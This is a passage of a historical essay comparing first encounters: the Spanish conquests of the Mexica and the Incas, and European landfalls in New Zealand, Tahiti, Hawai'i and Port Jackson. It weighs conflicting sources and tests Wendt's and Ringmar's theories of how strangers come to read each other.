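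The Mexica could not stop the ships that brought the Spaniards men, horses and powder. Seven arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. Later, during the siege, the Mexica captured and sacrificed some forty Spaniards, and many of the Spaniards' allies went home. Townsend notices that in Cortés's account the allies return just after another ship has landed, whereas the usual story is that they came back when Nahua priests had promised a Mexica victory within eight days and none came. The city, which smallpox had helped to weaken, fell on 13 August 1521, when its enemies captured Cuauhtémoc.

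How unequal the war looks depends on whose figures one uses.

- Restall has 450 Spaniards leaving Cuba with Cortés, and Grunberg has nearly 600.
- For the whole war, Grunberg counts about 2,100 Spaniards. The New York Review of Books gives Restall's range as 2,600 to 3,000, with 980 in the city on its last day.
- Townsend puts the population of Tenochtitlan at a quarter of a million. Restall puts it at 60,000, and Grunberg accuses him of shrinking the city to suit his argument.
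- Rinke, according to Ramírez, thinks that Indigenous allies made up as much as 99 percent of the besieging force. Restall's ratio is one Spaniard in two hundred.

Restall and Rinke at least agree on the last point, so it is odd to describe the siege only as a Spanish victory over the Mexica. The Tlaxcalans wanted to break the Mexica power that had hemmed them in, and they succeeded. Indigenous nobles kept their rank and went on governing their cities for generations. But the Tlaxcalans had judged the Spaniards by the few hundred they could see, and settlers kept arriving while epidemics and forced labour killed most of the Indigenous population. Fitch notes that by the time Muñoz Camargo wrote his history, even the Tlaxcalans had doubts about Spanish rule.

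## The Spaniards and the Incas, 1532–1537

Eleven years after Tenochtitlan fell, Francisco Pizarro led 168 Spaniards into the mountains of Peru to find the ruler Atahualpa. The Inca empire covered most of the Andes and was just coming out of a civil war. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had spread through the region ahead of the Spaniards, and many historians think it killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the mid-1520s. Two of his sons then claimed the throne. Huascar held Cuzco, the capital, and Atahualpa had his support in the north, around Quito. According to the art historian Herring, in *Art and Vision in the Inca Empire*, the brothers mostly competed for the backing of nobles and regional lords, and sent large armies against each other only towards the end. Atahualpa's generals won in 1532 and had just captured Huascar when the Spaniards came up from the coast.

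### What each side had heard

The Incas had no alphabet, so the written Andean accounts date from decades later. The fullest description of what Atahualpa heard comes from Juan de Betanzos, a Spaniard who spoke Quechua, the Inca language, and wrote his history in 1551. His wife had been Atahualpa's principal wife, and he learned much from her relatives, who had reason to present Atahualpa well. *[G]Ente es esta de que no se puede tomar entendimiento* (Peña, 2014) compares his version with seven by Spaniards on the expedition.

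In Betanzos's account, messengers from the coast told Atahualpa about pale, bearded people who rode on very large "sheep", the Spaniards' usual word for llamas. Each man had a piece of silver hanging from his belt, shaped like the stick that women use to press down their weaving. The coastal people called the strangers *viracocha*, after the creator god. Atahualpa asked later messengers how the silver things cut and whether the strangers ate their meat raw or ate people. He wanted to withdraw into difficult country, but his captains told him to find out first whether the strangers destroyed people or did them good.

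Atahualpa's best informant was a noble called Ciquinchara, who had followed the Spaniards on their march. Ciquinchara had noticed that they ate, drank and mended their clothes. They carried water in jars across dry country, where gods could have made springs. They took whatever gold, cloth and women they liked, and led their porters on iron chains. He called them *supai*, demons, and wanted them dead. Atahualpa replied that they might still be gods who had come in anger, and sent him back with two gold cups to look again.

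Francisco's brother Hernando Pizarro described a much more confident Atahualpa in his *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo*, written in 1533. According to the letter, Atahualpa said the morning after his capture that one of his captains had told him the Christians were not warriors, that they unsaddled their horses at night and that 200 men could defeat them all. He said a chief near San Miguel, the Spanish settlement on the coast, had misled him too. The Spaniards had also sent an Andean chief to Atahualpa's camp as a messenger, and he warned Atahualpa's uncle about their swords, guns and horses. Atahualpa's people answered that the Christians were few, that their horses carried no weapons and that they had only two guns.

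Both men had a motive for telling the story as they did. Hernando wanted his prisoner to look arrogant. Betanzos had married into a family that needed an explanation for Atahualpa's failure to attack, and religious doubt was more creditable than carelessness or cowardice. But Atahualpa's actions fit Hernando's account better. He left the mountain passes unguarded, although Hernando admitted that defenders could very easily have stopped the Spaniards there.

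Pizarro got his information from envoys, local chiefs and men whom the Spaniards tortured. Atahualpa's envoys promised friendship, but the tortured men said that he was waiting to fight. When a chief said that Atahualpa had 50,000 men, Pizarro thought this was a mistake until someone explained how Andean people counted. Some of Pizarro's men wanted to take the easier road south along the coast. He refused because the Incas would think the Spaniards had turned aside out of fear.

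Pizarro understood the politics better. The anthropologist Covey, in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, points out that coastal lords and Inca messengers had told Pizarro that Huascar was the acknowledged ruler. Pizarro nevertheless congratulated Atahualpa on his victory and offered to subdue any lord who resisted him. The Spaniards understood less about the society they were entering. Hernando called the temples mosques and thought Cuzco was the ruler's name.

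### Two days at Cajamarca

The Spaniards reached the town of Cajamarca late on Friday, 15 November 1532, cold and wet, and found it almost empty. Atahualpa was in a camp across the valley. The Spaniards estimated his army at 40,000 or more, and twenty years later Inca nobles remembered about 87,000 fighting men. Herring thinks the camp held well over 100,000 people, including servants and families.

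Francisco Pizarro sent Hernando de Soto to Atahualpa's camp with a small party of horsemen. Pizarro's brother Hernando feared losing the expedition's best riders, so Pizarro sent him after them with twenty more. Atahualpa sat with his eyes lowered while one of his chiefs answered for him. Peña explains that an Inca ruler showed his dignity in this way, though the Spaniards took it for submission. Atahualpa began to speak for himself when Hernando Pizarro arrived.

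Hernando offered Pizarro's help against any enemy Atahualpa named. Atahualpa mentioned some rebels four days' march away and said that the Christians could go and help his troops. Hernando answered that ten horsemen would be enough, and that the Inca troops would be needed only to hunt for people in hiding. Hernando wrote that Atahualpa smiled "like a man who did not think so much of us".

De Soto also showed what his horse could do. In the earliest printed account, which scholars often attribute to the soldier Cristóbal de Mena, de Soto rode so close that the horse's breath lifted the fringe on Atahualpa's forehead, and Atahualpa did not move. Two members of the embassy described a friendlier display. Juan Ruiz de Arce wrote that Atahualpa asked to see a horse run, while Miguel de Estete wrote that de Soto offered and Atahualpa agreed. Hernando left the episode out of his account. Peña suspects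 that the Pizarros did not want to share the credit with de Soto, who had earlier tried to break away from them.

Several of these writers agree that some of Atahualpa's men backed away from the horse and that he had them killed for it; one put the number at 300. The display had given him good evidence of how foot soldiers would react to cavalry, but he seems to have treated their fear as a failure of discipline.

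Atahualpa also offered the visitors maize beer. According to Covey, this was an Inca sign that they were now his subjects. In *An Inca Account of the Conquest of Peru*, a history dictated to a missionary in 1570, Atahualpa's nephew Titu Cusi Yupanqui, the second-last independent Inca ruler, remembered the scene as an insult. PBS's *Encounter at Cajamarca* quotes his complaint that his uncle received the Spaniards well, with beer in gold cups, and that they poured it on the floor.

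The witnesses disagree about whether Atahualpa offered food or drink at all, and about how the visitors drank it. If they did drink, each side could have left satisfied with its own interpretation. Atahualpa could reasonably think he had gained some unusual auxiliaries, since the foreigners had just offered to fight his enemies and had now accepted his beer, while for the Spaniards it was only a drink with a man they planned to capture. This would have been another double mistaken identity, though it would have lasted only one night.

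While de Soto and Hernando were at the camp, the other Spaniards put their guns on a platform in Cajamarca's main square and hid mounted men in the surrounding buildings. They expected a night attack. One of them later recalled that men wet themselves in terror.

The next day, Atahualpa kept changing his plans. He put off his visit until the afternoon and sent word that he would come armed, because the Christians had come armed to his camp. He set out at noon but stopped less than a mile from the town, pitched his tents and announced that he would sleep there. Pizarro replied that he was holding supper for him. Atahualpa then agreed to come at once, unarmed, and left his armed men behind. Hernando Pizarro estimated the procession at five or six thousand people and said they had small darts and slings hidden under their shirts. Hundreds of men in livery went ahead of Atahualpa's litter, singing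 and sweeping straw from the road.

The square was empty when Atahualpa's party arrived. About a dozen of his men climbed to a small fortress and planted a banner, which fits Herring's view that the entry was a ceremony of possession. Atahualpa thought the Spaniards might have run away. Covey recounts that his people found them hiding in the buildings, and that he called them out and demanded compensation for their thefts and killings. Only a Dominican friar, Vicente de Valverde, came forward, carrying a cross and a book. He spoke about Christianity through an interpreter, and Atahualpa looked at the book, which ended up on the ground. Valverde went back to Pizarro, who gave the signal to attack.

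The guns went off and the horsemen charged out of the buildings. Pizarro's men cut down the litter-bearers until the litter fell, and Pizarro dragged Atahualpa away, taking a cut on the hand from one of his own men. The crowd could not get out of the square quickly, and riders chased those who escaped. Herring puts the dead at five or six thousand, about as many people as Hernando counted in the whole procession, so the figure is probably close to an upper limit. The armed men outside the town did not resist because it was dark.

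### The Requirement and the book

Valverde's speech had a legal purpose. Around 1513, the jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios had drafted the Requirement, a text for Spaniards to read to Indigenous people before attacking them. It set out the authority of the pope and the Spanish monarchs and demanded obedience to both. In 1526, Charles V forbade conquest without first telling the inhabitants that they could submit peacefully. *Atahualpa y el libro* (Mac Cormack, 1988) explains that Spanish jurists accepted an explicit refusal of Christianity as one ground for lawful conquest.

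Captains treated the Requirement as a formality. *Failing to Marvel* (Seed, 1991) cites Lewis Hanke's examples of Spaniards who read it to trees and empty huts, or muttered it outside a sleeping village before attacking. Some read it from a ship's deck as they approached an island. Seed presumes that Valverde recited it at Cajamarca, but in Hernando's letter Valverde says only that he is a priest who has come to teach the faith.

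Even a perfect reading would have been a strange way to make an offer, because Atahualpa did not know that anyone disputed his sovereignty or that the way he handled a book could count as a reason for war. The chronicler Pedro Cieza de León, who questioned men who had been there, thought Atahualpa would have needed a quite different explanation. According to Mac Cormack, Cieza could find no just cause for the conquest in what happened. Miguel Cabello de Valboa remarked that every day God forgave much worse sins than dropping a book.

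Seed compares four accounts of how it fell. Francisco de Xerez was Pizarro's secretary, and Titu Cusi was Atahualpa's nephew. Felipe Guaman Poma de Ayala came from a family of native lords whom the Incas had defeated. Garcilaso de la Vega had a Spanish father and an Inca mother, and wrote in Spain.

| Account | How the book reached the ground | Reason given or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Xerez, 1534 | Atahualpa hit the friar's arm, opened the book himself and threw it five or six paces | He was proud, and writing did not impress him |
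| Titu Cusi Yupanqui, 1570 | Atahualpa threw it down | The Spaniards had poured away his maize beer |
| Guaman Poma, 1615 | Atahualpa turned the pages and flung it from him | The friar had said that the book told him about God, but it did not speak |
| Garcilaso, 1617 | The friar dropped it when a sudden shout made him jump up | Nobody meant any offence, and the interpreter was bad |

Seed argues that historians cannot choose between the versions by counting which appears most often. The Spanish witnesses may agree because they shared assumptions. Xerez complained that Atahualpa did not marvel at the letters or the paper "like other Indians", and Seed finds that Europeans expected people to marvel at writing in many places over several centuries. Titu Cusi treats the book and the beer alike, with each side throwing down something the other held sacred. In Garcilaso's version, the interpreter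 explained the Trinity as three gods and one more, making four. Garcilaso blamed this partly on the Quechua language, and Seed criticises him for accepting that Spanish was superior.

She deliberately sets aside the question of what happened, which suits a study of storytelling, but the question can still be partly answered. The Spaniards had hidden their cavalry and arranged the signal before Atahualpa entered the square, so Valverde's book cannot explain why they set the trap. It may have determined when they sprang it, and it also gave them a justification. Mac Cormack notes that, in Mena's account, Valverde handed the book over expecting Atahualpa to kiss it, as Catholics did with a liturgical book.

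### Covey's case against the battle

Covey sees the attack at Cajamarca as a violent betrayal of ongoing diplomacy, and objects to popular writers such as Jared Diamond calling it a battle. The two sides had exchanged messages for weeks, and the Spaniards had brought gifts and offered military help. Atahualpa left his veterans behind when he came to the square for a meeting that both sides had agreed to.

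He also doubts that the Spaniards thought they had conquered an empire that evening. Iberian knights had long captured nobles for ransom, and Pizarro's men knew ballads about El Cid doing it. Spanish forces had captured Francis I of France at Pavia in 1525, and Pope Clement VII surrendered to Charles V's soldiers during the sack of Rome in 1527. Both went free after making concessions and payments. Herring gives a precedent from the Americas, where European slavers had used this kind of ambush for decades. Pizarro could have taken the method from the slavers and the idea of a ransom from Europe, and he may also have known how Cortés had treated Moctezuma.

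Covey is persuasive about the Spanish plan but less so about Atahualpa's good faith. Hernando reported that Inca messengers had warned some servant girls to run away because Atahualpa was coming to kill the Christians. The Spaniards needed an excuse for the massacre, so this story deserves suspicion. But Atahualpa had asked about defeating them, or at least listened to a captain who said it would be easy. He may have intended to take them into his service, to seize them, or to wait until he saw them before deciding.

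Covey's claim that Atahualpa was a rebel with no right to rule is also open to doubt. Herring points out that this view suited Huascar's supporters, and also Pizarro's, since killing a usurper was not regicide. Covey's sources for what Pizarro knew appeared in 1534, after the Spaniards had killed Atahualpa. Inca succession often involved fighting, and Pachacuti, whom the Incas remembered as their greatest ruler, had seized power.

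### Which belief did the damage

Unlike Moctezuma, Atahualpa could easily have kept the Spaniards out by blocking a mountain pass, so the simple version of the stranger at the gate fits him better. Suppose he put the chance of hostility at 60 percent, which seems fair given that he had heard about the robberies and the chained porters. If he also believed that 200 men could defeat the Spaniards, meeting them was worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, slightly better than turning them away. If a hostile guest meant a loss of 100 instead of 5, meeting them was worth 4 − 60 = −56, and it would have been worse than turning them away even at a 10 percent chance of hostility.

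Ciquinchara had been right about the strangers' intentions. If Atahualpa had fully believed him, he would have stayed away or attacked, even while underestimating them as fighters, because meeting guests he knew were hostile could only hurt him. His doubt about whether they were thieves or angry gods therefore mattered, but he would not have needed to resolve it if he had understood what they could do. If he had already decided to seize them, he was wrong only about their capabilities.

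Atahualpa's mistake affected several decisions. He let the Spaniards through the passes and gave them a walled square to sleep in, then entered it himself with his best troops behind him. The report that the Spaniards unsaddled their horses at night might also explain why he came so late in the day. He knew that an army could capture a ruler, since his own had just captured Huascar. But he did not foresee that such a small force could capture him beside his own camp, or that his army would be almost useless afterward.

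### The ransom

Atahualpa began to understand the Spaniards within hours. He saw them collecting gold and told them not to bother with so little. He offered to fill a room with gold in exchange for his freedom. The room was about 35 feet long and 17 or 18 feet wide, and the gold would reach a line one and a half times the height of a man. Covey's account also includes two rooms of silver. Pizarro let Atahualpa hold court in the meantime.

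Atahualpa also worked out that Pizarro could use a rival against him. He told Pizarro that Huascar was on his way as a prisoner, but secretly ordered his men to kill Huascar. According to Hernando Pizarro, Atahualpa feared that the Spaniards would put Huascar back on the throne. He was right about how Pizarro thought, but Pizarro had other Inca princes to choose from.

The gold came more slowly than Atahualpa had promised, and the Spaniards heard rumours of armies gathering. Hernando took twenty horsemen and a few foot soldiers to look for one of these armies, but found gold and silver instead. He then travelled for 22 days to the temple of Pachacamac on the coast, where the keepers denied having any gold. A chief there told him that the temple's god had said people need not fear the horses. Hernando tortured an old attendant over this claim. On the way back he heard that Atahualpa's chief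 general had 35,000 men. The general had counted them on knotted cords in front of the Spaniards.

Each side was now learning a great deal about the other, but the ransom left them with a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes. Once Atahualpa had paid, he had nothing left to withhold, and if the Spaniards released him he could return with his army. Francis I's captors expected to keep dealing with France, and other kings were watching them, but Atahualpa had no such protection. The Spaniards accused him of plotting an attack, tried him hastily on what Covey considers little evidence, and garrotted him on 26 July 1533.

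### Manco Inca

Pizarro put another Inca prince on the throne rather than claim it for Spain, and when that prince died, he chose Manco. According to the chapter titles of Betanzos's history in UBC Press' *Narrative of the Incas*, Pizarro named Manco as Inca, and Manco then plotted a rebellion, escaped from Hernando, and besieged Cuzco.

Manco first cooperated with the Spaniards for much the same reason as the Tlaxcalans. Atahualpa's generals had taken Cuzco and punished Huascar's supporters there, and the Spaniards were fighting those generals. According to Manco's son Titu Cusi, Manco also thought the Spaniards might come from the creator god, and sent them gold cups with an invitation to enter his country. Later he told them angrily that they were sons of *supai*, the devil. Peña notes that Titu Cusi wanted the Spanish king to recognise him as the lawful ruler, so it helped him to portray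 his father as generous and wronged by the Spaniards. Ciquinchara also uses the word *supai* in Betanzos, and it is hard to tell whether people used it in the 1530s or whether it later became the usual way to tell the story.

By early 1536 Manco knew what the Spaniards wanted and could use it against them. Hernando let him leave Cuzco after he promised to bring back a gold statue. Instead he returned with an enormous army and trapped fewer than 200 Spaniards, along with their Andean allies, in the city. His slingers fired heated stones into the thatched roofs and burned down much of Cuzco.

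Pizarro sent columns of horsemen from Lima, his new capital on the coast, to relieve the city. The Inca general Quizo Yupanqui let them ride into narrow gorges, then blocked their way out and had boulders rolled down on them. Most of the riders died. Atahualpa could have done this in 1532, as Hernando had recognised at the time.

The Incas also learned to use Spanish equipment. Dyck, reviewing Covey's later book on the conquest, mentions that the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. When Hernando attacked Manco's base at Ollantaytambo, the defenders flooded the plain so that the Spanish horses could hardly move. Spaniards saw Manco on horseback with a lance.

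These methods depended on the terrain. Quizo Yupanqui went on to attack Lima, where the land is flat, and Spanish cavalry killed him and scattered his army. At Cuzco, many of Manco's soldiers were farmers who had to go home to plant. The Spaniards could also replace their losses. Ships brought men and horses from other colonies, and in 1537 Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner, returned from Chile with several hundred men.

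The Incas' divisions had also slowed their learning. Atahualpa's generals were the first to learn how the Spaniards fought, but Manco was then helping the Spaniards against them. By the time he changed sides, those generals were dead and many Andean peoples had made their own arrangements with the Spaniards. In 1532 the Incas could have defeated 168 men without understanding them well. Four years later they understood them much better, but were fighting a colony with ports, reinforcements and local allies.

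Manco withdrew to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba. Spanish troops raided his town there in 1537, taking large amounts of gold and silver and capturing the young Titu Cusi, but Manco escaped. His successors kept an independent Inca government there until 1572.

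## Landfalls in the Pacific, 1642–1788

Unlike Pizarro, who had interpreters and meant to conquer, most of the European captains who came upon Pacific islands over the next two and a half centuries could barely talk to the people they met, and first wanted water, vegetables and fresh meat. Many of these meetings lasted only days. Historians can follow some of them almost gesture by gesture, but only through the visitors' journals, because the hosts had no writing.

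### Wendt's theory of first encounters

Alexander Wendt argued, in reply to realists, that strangers begin building a shared frame from their first gestures. Realists hold that where no government stands above states, nobody can safely trust a stranger, so it is prudent to assume the worst. Wendt answers that two sides with no history have no grounds yet for thinking each other enemies, and that they find out whether they are through how they act toward each other.

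Ringmar (2020), in *Constructivism and 'First Encounters'*, summarises the version of the first encounter in Wendt's 1999 book. Each side brings bodily needs and an idea of the role it means to play. Someone who sees himself as a conqueror treats the other as conquered, while a missionary treats the other as a possible convert. One side makes a gesture that fits its role, and the other has to guess what it means, partly by asking what it would mean by the same gesture, before responding. After enough of these exchanges, each side has taught the other what to expect. They can become enemies this way if they begin with suspicion, or friends if they begin with trust.

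Wendt imagines first contact with aliens. If a single spaceship arrived and its crew seemed to say that they came in peace, people would be on their guard but would probably try to reassure them in return. If a thousand ships arrived and destroyed New York, people would immediately treat the aliens as a threat.

The two sides may be trying to teach different lessons. According to Wendt, if one side can reward behaviour that fits its own definition of the situation and punish behaviour that doesn't, it controls how both come to see that situation. He also accepts that one predator can force everyone it meets to take up arms. So the theory allows for violence but implies that early gestures should matter a great deal.

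### Trumpets in Golden Bay

Abel Tasman was searching for a southern continent for the Dutch East India Company when he anchored two ships off New Zealand's South Island on 18 December 1642. According to New Zealand Geographic's *Abel Tasman*, his orders warned him that the people of the south were "rough" and "wild", but told him to keep his men from harming them.

About an hour after sunset, two canoes came out. Tasman wrote in his journal, which Project Gutenberg Australia publishes in English, that the men in the canoes called out in rough, hollow voices and stopped a stone's throw away. They blew several times on something that sounded like a Moorish trumpet. Tasman told a sailor who knew a little trumpet to play some tunes in answer, and the second mate of the other ship, a former trumpeter, did the same. The two sides took turns playing until it was nearly dark and the canoes left.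 Tasman doubled the watch and ordered his men to keep their weapons ready.

In the morning a canoe with thirteen men approached. The Dutch held up white linen and knives, but the men would not come closer and went back to shore. Tasman's council still decided to move the ships closer to shore, because these people "apparently sought our friendship". When seven more canoes appeared, one of the skippers sent a boat with seven men to tell his ship's mates not to let too many visitors on board. As the boat was returning, a canoe rammed it. The attackers killed three of the Dutch and mortally wounded a fourth.

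There is good evidence that the Dutch expected the canoes to make peace, since a second journal from the voyage, in NZETC's *Historical Records of New Zealand Vol. II*, also records this. The trouble they had imagined was a crowd climbing aboard, so they sent a small boat through the canoes to warn against it.

The Māori view of the encounter is much less certain. NZHistory's *First known encounter between Māori and Europeans* treats the calls and the trumpet as a ritual challenge, possibly meant to frighten off dangerous spirits. If so, Tasman's trumpeters accepted a challenge without knowing it. But Waitangi Treaty Grounds notes that Māori used shell trumpets to announce, warn or welcome. NZ Herald reports that invaders later destroyed Ngāti Tūmatakōkiri, the tribe in the bay, and that its account of the meeting, which could have settled the matter, was lost. The usual interpretation therefore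 depends on Tasman's description and on what people know of Māori custom from other times and places.

Even if it is right, it may not explain the attack. The archaeologist Ian Barber told the Otago Daily Times, in *Food fears sparked attack on Tasman crew*, that the Dutch had headed straight for the best gardens in the bay in the middle of the sweet potato season, then sent two boats inshore to explore. The Prow's *The first meeting* lists several other possibilities. The tribe was used to raids and may have been guarding its territory. People may have feared that the ships would wake a monster in a nearby cave, or may have heard how Europeans treated islanders elsewhere. Barber's explanation is hard to test, but it starts from something the Dutch did. It also doesn't depend on a misunderstanding, since Tasman did want to land and take what he could find.

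The Prow and Waitangi Treaty Grounds both add that the Dutch fired a cannon on the first evening. Tasman's entry records only that his men cleaned the guns and put them back, with no mention of a shot, so the claim is too uncertain to support much of an argument.

As the Dutch sailed away, eleven more canoes came towards them. A shot hit a man in the largest canoe who was holding a small white flag. The Prow suggests the flag may have been a sign of peace, and he may have been copying the linen the Dutch had waved that morning. But white cloth had no fixed meaning in the Pacific. In Tahiti, 125 years later, men hoisted white streamers just before they renewed an attack.

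### Stones and green branches in Tahiti

That attack was on HMS *Dolphin*, whose captain, Samuel Wallis, reached Tahiti on 19 June 1767 with many of his crew sick. *Journal of Captain Wallis* describes several days in which trade, theft and small fights went on together. Islanders sold pigs and fruit for nails. They filled two water casks for the British and kept the rest. Canoes ran at the ship's boats, and the boats' crews fired on them. *Hawkesworth Vol 2*, the edited version that the public read, reports one man killed on 21 June, while Wallis's journal reports only a man badly wounded.

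On the morning of 24 June, Wallis noticed that the large canoes around his ship carried little except round stones, and he kept armed men on watch. Men sang and blew conch shells while women in other canoes made sexual gestures to the crew. A man sitting on a canopy on a large double canoe came alongside and sent up a bunch of red and yellow feathers. Wallis took them for a present and was looking for something to give in return when the man threw a coconut branch into the air. People in the canoes then pelted the ship with stones from every side.

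The branch was clearly the signal to attack, because hundreds of people acted on it at once. The feathers are harder to interpret. Tahitians held red feathers sacred, so these may have been an offering or part of a rite before battle as easily as a trick, and Wallis had no way to know which.

Wallis estimated that he faced 300 canoes and 2,000 men. His cannon drove them off, but they regrouped and attacked the stern, while others made for the bow. He thought they had noticed that no shots had come from there. If he was right, they had learned something about his guns within minutes, but not that he could also fire from the bow. A shot from the bow cut one of the leading canoes in two, and all the attackers fled.

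A lieutenant then landed, hoisted a pendant (a long narrow flag), and claimed the island for George III. An old man danced around the flag, and others laid two pigs at its foot. By morning the flag was gone. The Tahitians sewed its red cloth into a feathered girdle that their highest chiefs wore when they took office, and William Bligh saw the cloth there in 1792. The joke in Hawkesworth's version, that the Tahitians had learned to despise the flag, was therefore wrong. Both sides had treated it as a sign of sovereignty, the British of their king's and the Tahitians of their chiefs'.

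That same morning, 26 June, Wallis saw crowds moving through the woods and canoes taking on men with large bags. He decided it was "necessary to conquer them in the beginning". His gunners fired on the canoes, into the woods and at a hill where women and children had gathered to watch. His carpenters then destroyed more than fifty canoes. The bags turned out to hold stones, which supports his belief that a second attack was coming but hardly explains the shots at the hill.

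In the afternoon about ten people came out of the woods with green branches. They left pigs, dogs and bundles of cloth on the beach. The British took the pigs, untied the dogs, left the cloth, and put down hatchets and nails in exchange. Nobody touched the hatchets. Someone on board guessed that the Tahitians were offended because the British had refused the cloth, so Wallis sent for it, and the Tahitians came down rejoicing and took everything. This is the best-supported reading of a signal in these encounters, because the British acted on their guess and saw it work.

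The next day an officer showed the old man some of the stones, to explain that the British had fired in self-defence. In Hawkesworth's account, the old man understood the argument but refused to accept it. In Wallis's journal, the old man made a furious speech to his own people about the stones, and nothing in it shows what he thought of the British argument.

Regular trade began that morning, with the Tahitians on one side of a river and the British on the other. This fits Wendt's point about power very well, because the British could punish an attack with cannon and reward a sale with iron, and they got the relationship they wanted. In Hawkesworth's account, the Tahitians became more afraid of muskets when the ship's surgeon shot some ducks in front of them, since until then they had felt the effects of guns without seeing how guns caused them.

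The Tahitians had some power too. Sailors stole nails from the ship to pay women for sex, and sellers soon refused small nails for pigs and held out for large spikes. The trade doesn't show that the Tahitians had accepted the British view of who was to blame. They may have been managing dangerous visitors until Wallis left, after about five weeks. Even Taaroa and Adams's *Memoirs of Arii Taimai*, which gives a Tahitian family's side, begins from Hawkesworth's account.

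### Cook in Hawai'i

James Cook first reached the Hawaiian islands in January 1778, at Kaua'i, where one of his lieutenants shot an islander dead during the first attempt to land. The two sides still traded. A year later Cook anchored at Kealakekua Bay, on the island of Hawai'i, and thousands of people came out to meet him. Priests led him to a temple, wrapped him in red cloth and called him Lono, a god's name. People lay face down as he passed. Cook accepted this as an honour that would help him get supplies.

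Cook left on 4 February 1779, but a gale damaged a mast and he was back within a week. The welcome was cooler and thefts increased. On the night of 13 February, someone took one of the ships' boats. Cook went ashore with marines to bring the ruler, Kalani'ōpu'u, aboard and hold him until the boat came back. He had taken hostages on other islands, and it had usually worked. The crowd on the beach saw armed foreigners leading away their king. Word then came that the British had killed a chief across the bay. Cook fired, and in the fight that followed the Hawaiians killed him and four marines.

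Several British officers described these events, and their accounts agree on most of the sequence. Anthropologists have argued fiercely over what the Hawaiians meant by calling Cook "Lono".

Marshall Sahlins argued in *Islands of History* (1985) that Hawaiians received Cook as Lono himself. Cook had arrived during the Makahiki, a season of about four months when priests carried Lono's image clockwise around the island. The image was a tall pole with a crosspiece and hanging white cloth, like a mast and sail. Cook had just sailed clockwise around the island and anchored beside one of Lono's chief temples. At a ceremony there, men held his arms out like the crosspiece. He also left at about the time Lono was due to leave. When he came back, the season was over and the king's own god had returned to power, so Lono's reappearance looked like a challenge to the king. For Sahlins, this explains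 why the Hawaiians' mood changed and helps to explain why they killed Cook.

Gananath Obeyesekere replied in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992) that Europeans, not Hawaiians, had made Cook a god. Europeans had told the same story about Cortés in Mexico. Hawaiians could see that Cook spoke no Hawaiian and knew nothing of his own supposed rites, and at the temple a priest had him kiss the image of another god. Obeyesekere thought the Hawaiians had made Cook a chief, with Lono as his title, because Kalani'ōpu'u was at war with Maui and wanted an ally. Commoners lay down before high chiefs as well as gods. Hawaiians might deify a great chief after his death, and later accounts of Cook's divinity came from people taught by missionaries.

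In *How "Natives" Think* (1995), Sahlins accused Obeyesekere of defending the Hawaiians by attributing European common sense to them. He argued that a Hawaiian god could appear as a man, so Hawaiians could see Cook eat and sleep and still take him for a god. His best evidence is that Cook's officers recorded in 1779, decades before any missionary arrived, that Hawaiians called him Lono and honoured him. After Cook's death, some Hawaiians asked the officers when Lono would come back.

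That rules out the idea that missionaries invented the whole story. It doesn't show what the name meant to those who used it, because the officers understood only some of the language, and what they could see and write down was similar for a god and a high chief. Both anthropologists tend to write as though "the Hawaiians" held one view. Lono's priests stayed friendly after the killing, and two of them secretly brought the British part of Cook's body while the king's warriors were still hostile. The priests may well have believed something that the warriors did not. *Oceanic Encounters* notes a further possibility in the wider Pacific debate, that islanders saw Europeans as living people, gods and ancestral spirits at once.

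Cook's death is easier to explain than the title Hawaiians gave him, Lono. Whether they thought he was a god, a chief or a troublesome foreigner, they had reason to stop him from taking their king hostage.

### Dancing at Port Jackson

The British ships bringing convicts to Australia began arriving at Botany Bay on 18 January 1788 and moved up the coast to Port Jackson, now Sydney Harbour, on the 26th. Three days later, a party exploring the harbour met Aboriginal men who pointed out a good landing place, "shouting and dancing". The naval officer William Bradley wrote that they mixed with the British "and all hands danced together". He also painted the scene, which Ringmar compares to children at a picnic. Ringmar dates this meeting three days after the British first saw land, but they had been on the coast for 11 days.

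The British took the dancing as a sign of friendship, and Bradley's fellow officer John Hunter described the same good humour at other meetings, where each side imitated the other's words and movements. There is no reason to doubt that people enjoyed themselves, but no surviving Aboriginal account shows what, if anything, the Aboriginal people thought they were agreeing to. They were still working out what the British were. At Botany Bay, some had been unsure whether the beardless strangers were men or women until an officer ordered a sailor to undress.

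The local Aboriginal people probably expected the British who arrived in 1788 to leave. Cook had stopped at Botany Bay in 1770, when two men opposed his landing and he fired at them, and he had sailed away after about a week. They could not have learned from a dance that roughly a thousand people were now landing to stay.

### Did the dancing come first?

Ringmar uses scenes like this to criticise Wendt. He thinks Wendt treats gestures like traffic signs, which matter only because they point to something else, here the other side's intentions. The people on these beaches danced for far longer than they needed to signal their intentions. Ringmar argues that moving together gave them what he calls carnal knowledge, a practical familiarity with how other people hold themselves and move, which the body acquires without words.

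Ringmar's most awkward example is from 1498, when about 24 armed men in a canoe off Trinidad refused to come near Columbus's ship. Columbus had a drum played and told some of his young men to dance, expecting this to attract them. The men in the canoe dropped their oars and shot arrows, and he answered with crossbows. Ringmar suggests that they took it for a war dance. He says dancing works when both sides join in, and the people in the canoe had no earlier dealings with the Spaniards to help them make sense of it.

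This reply is reasonable, but it concedes most of Wendt's point. Before people join a dance, they have to decide that it is safe, which means interpreting what the strangers are doing. In Ringmar's friendly cases, some sign of goodwill came first. At Port Jackson the men on shore had waved the boats in. In Tonga, in January 1643, Tasman had already invited people aboard when his crew played trumpets, a flute and a fiddle for them and danced. Five weeks earlier the same crew had played trumpets in the dark to men who stayed a stone's throw away, and the music had not helped. These cases give little reason to think that dancing created trust, though it may well have deepened it.

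Some of the examples are also weaker than they look. Ringmar describes Vasco da Gama dancing with people in southern Africa in December 1498, but this happened in 1497, the year New Zealand Geographic gives for da Gama's entry into the Indian Ocean. It was not a first meeting, because an earlier Portuguese expedition had killed a man there in a quarrel over water. The good feeling lasted only days. Da Gama's men came to suspect an ambush and fired cannon to scare people away. As the ships left, the local people pulled down the cross and pillar the Portuguese had put up.

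### What happened afterwards

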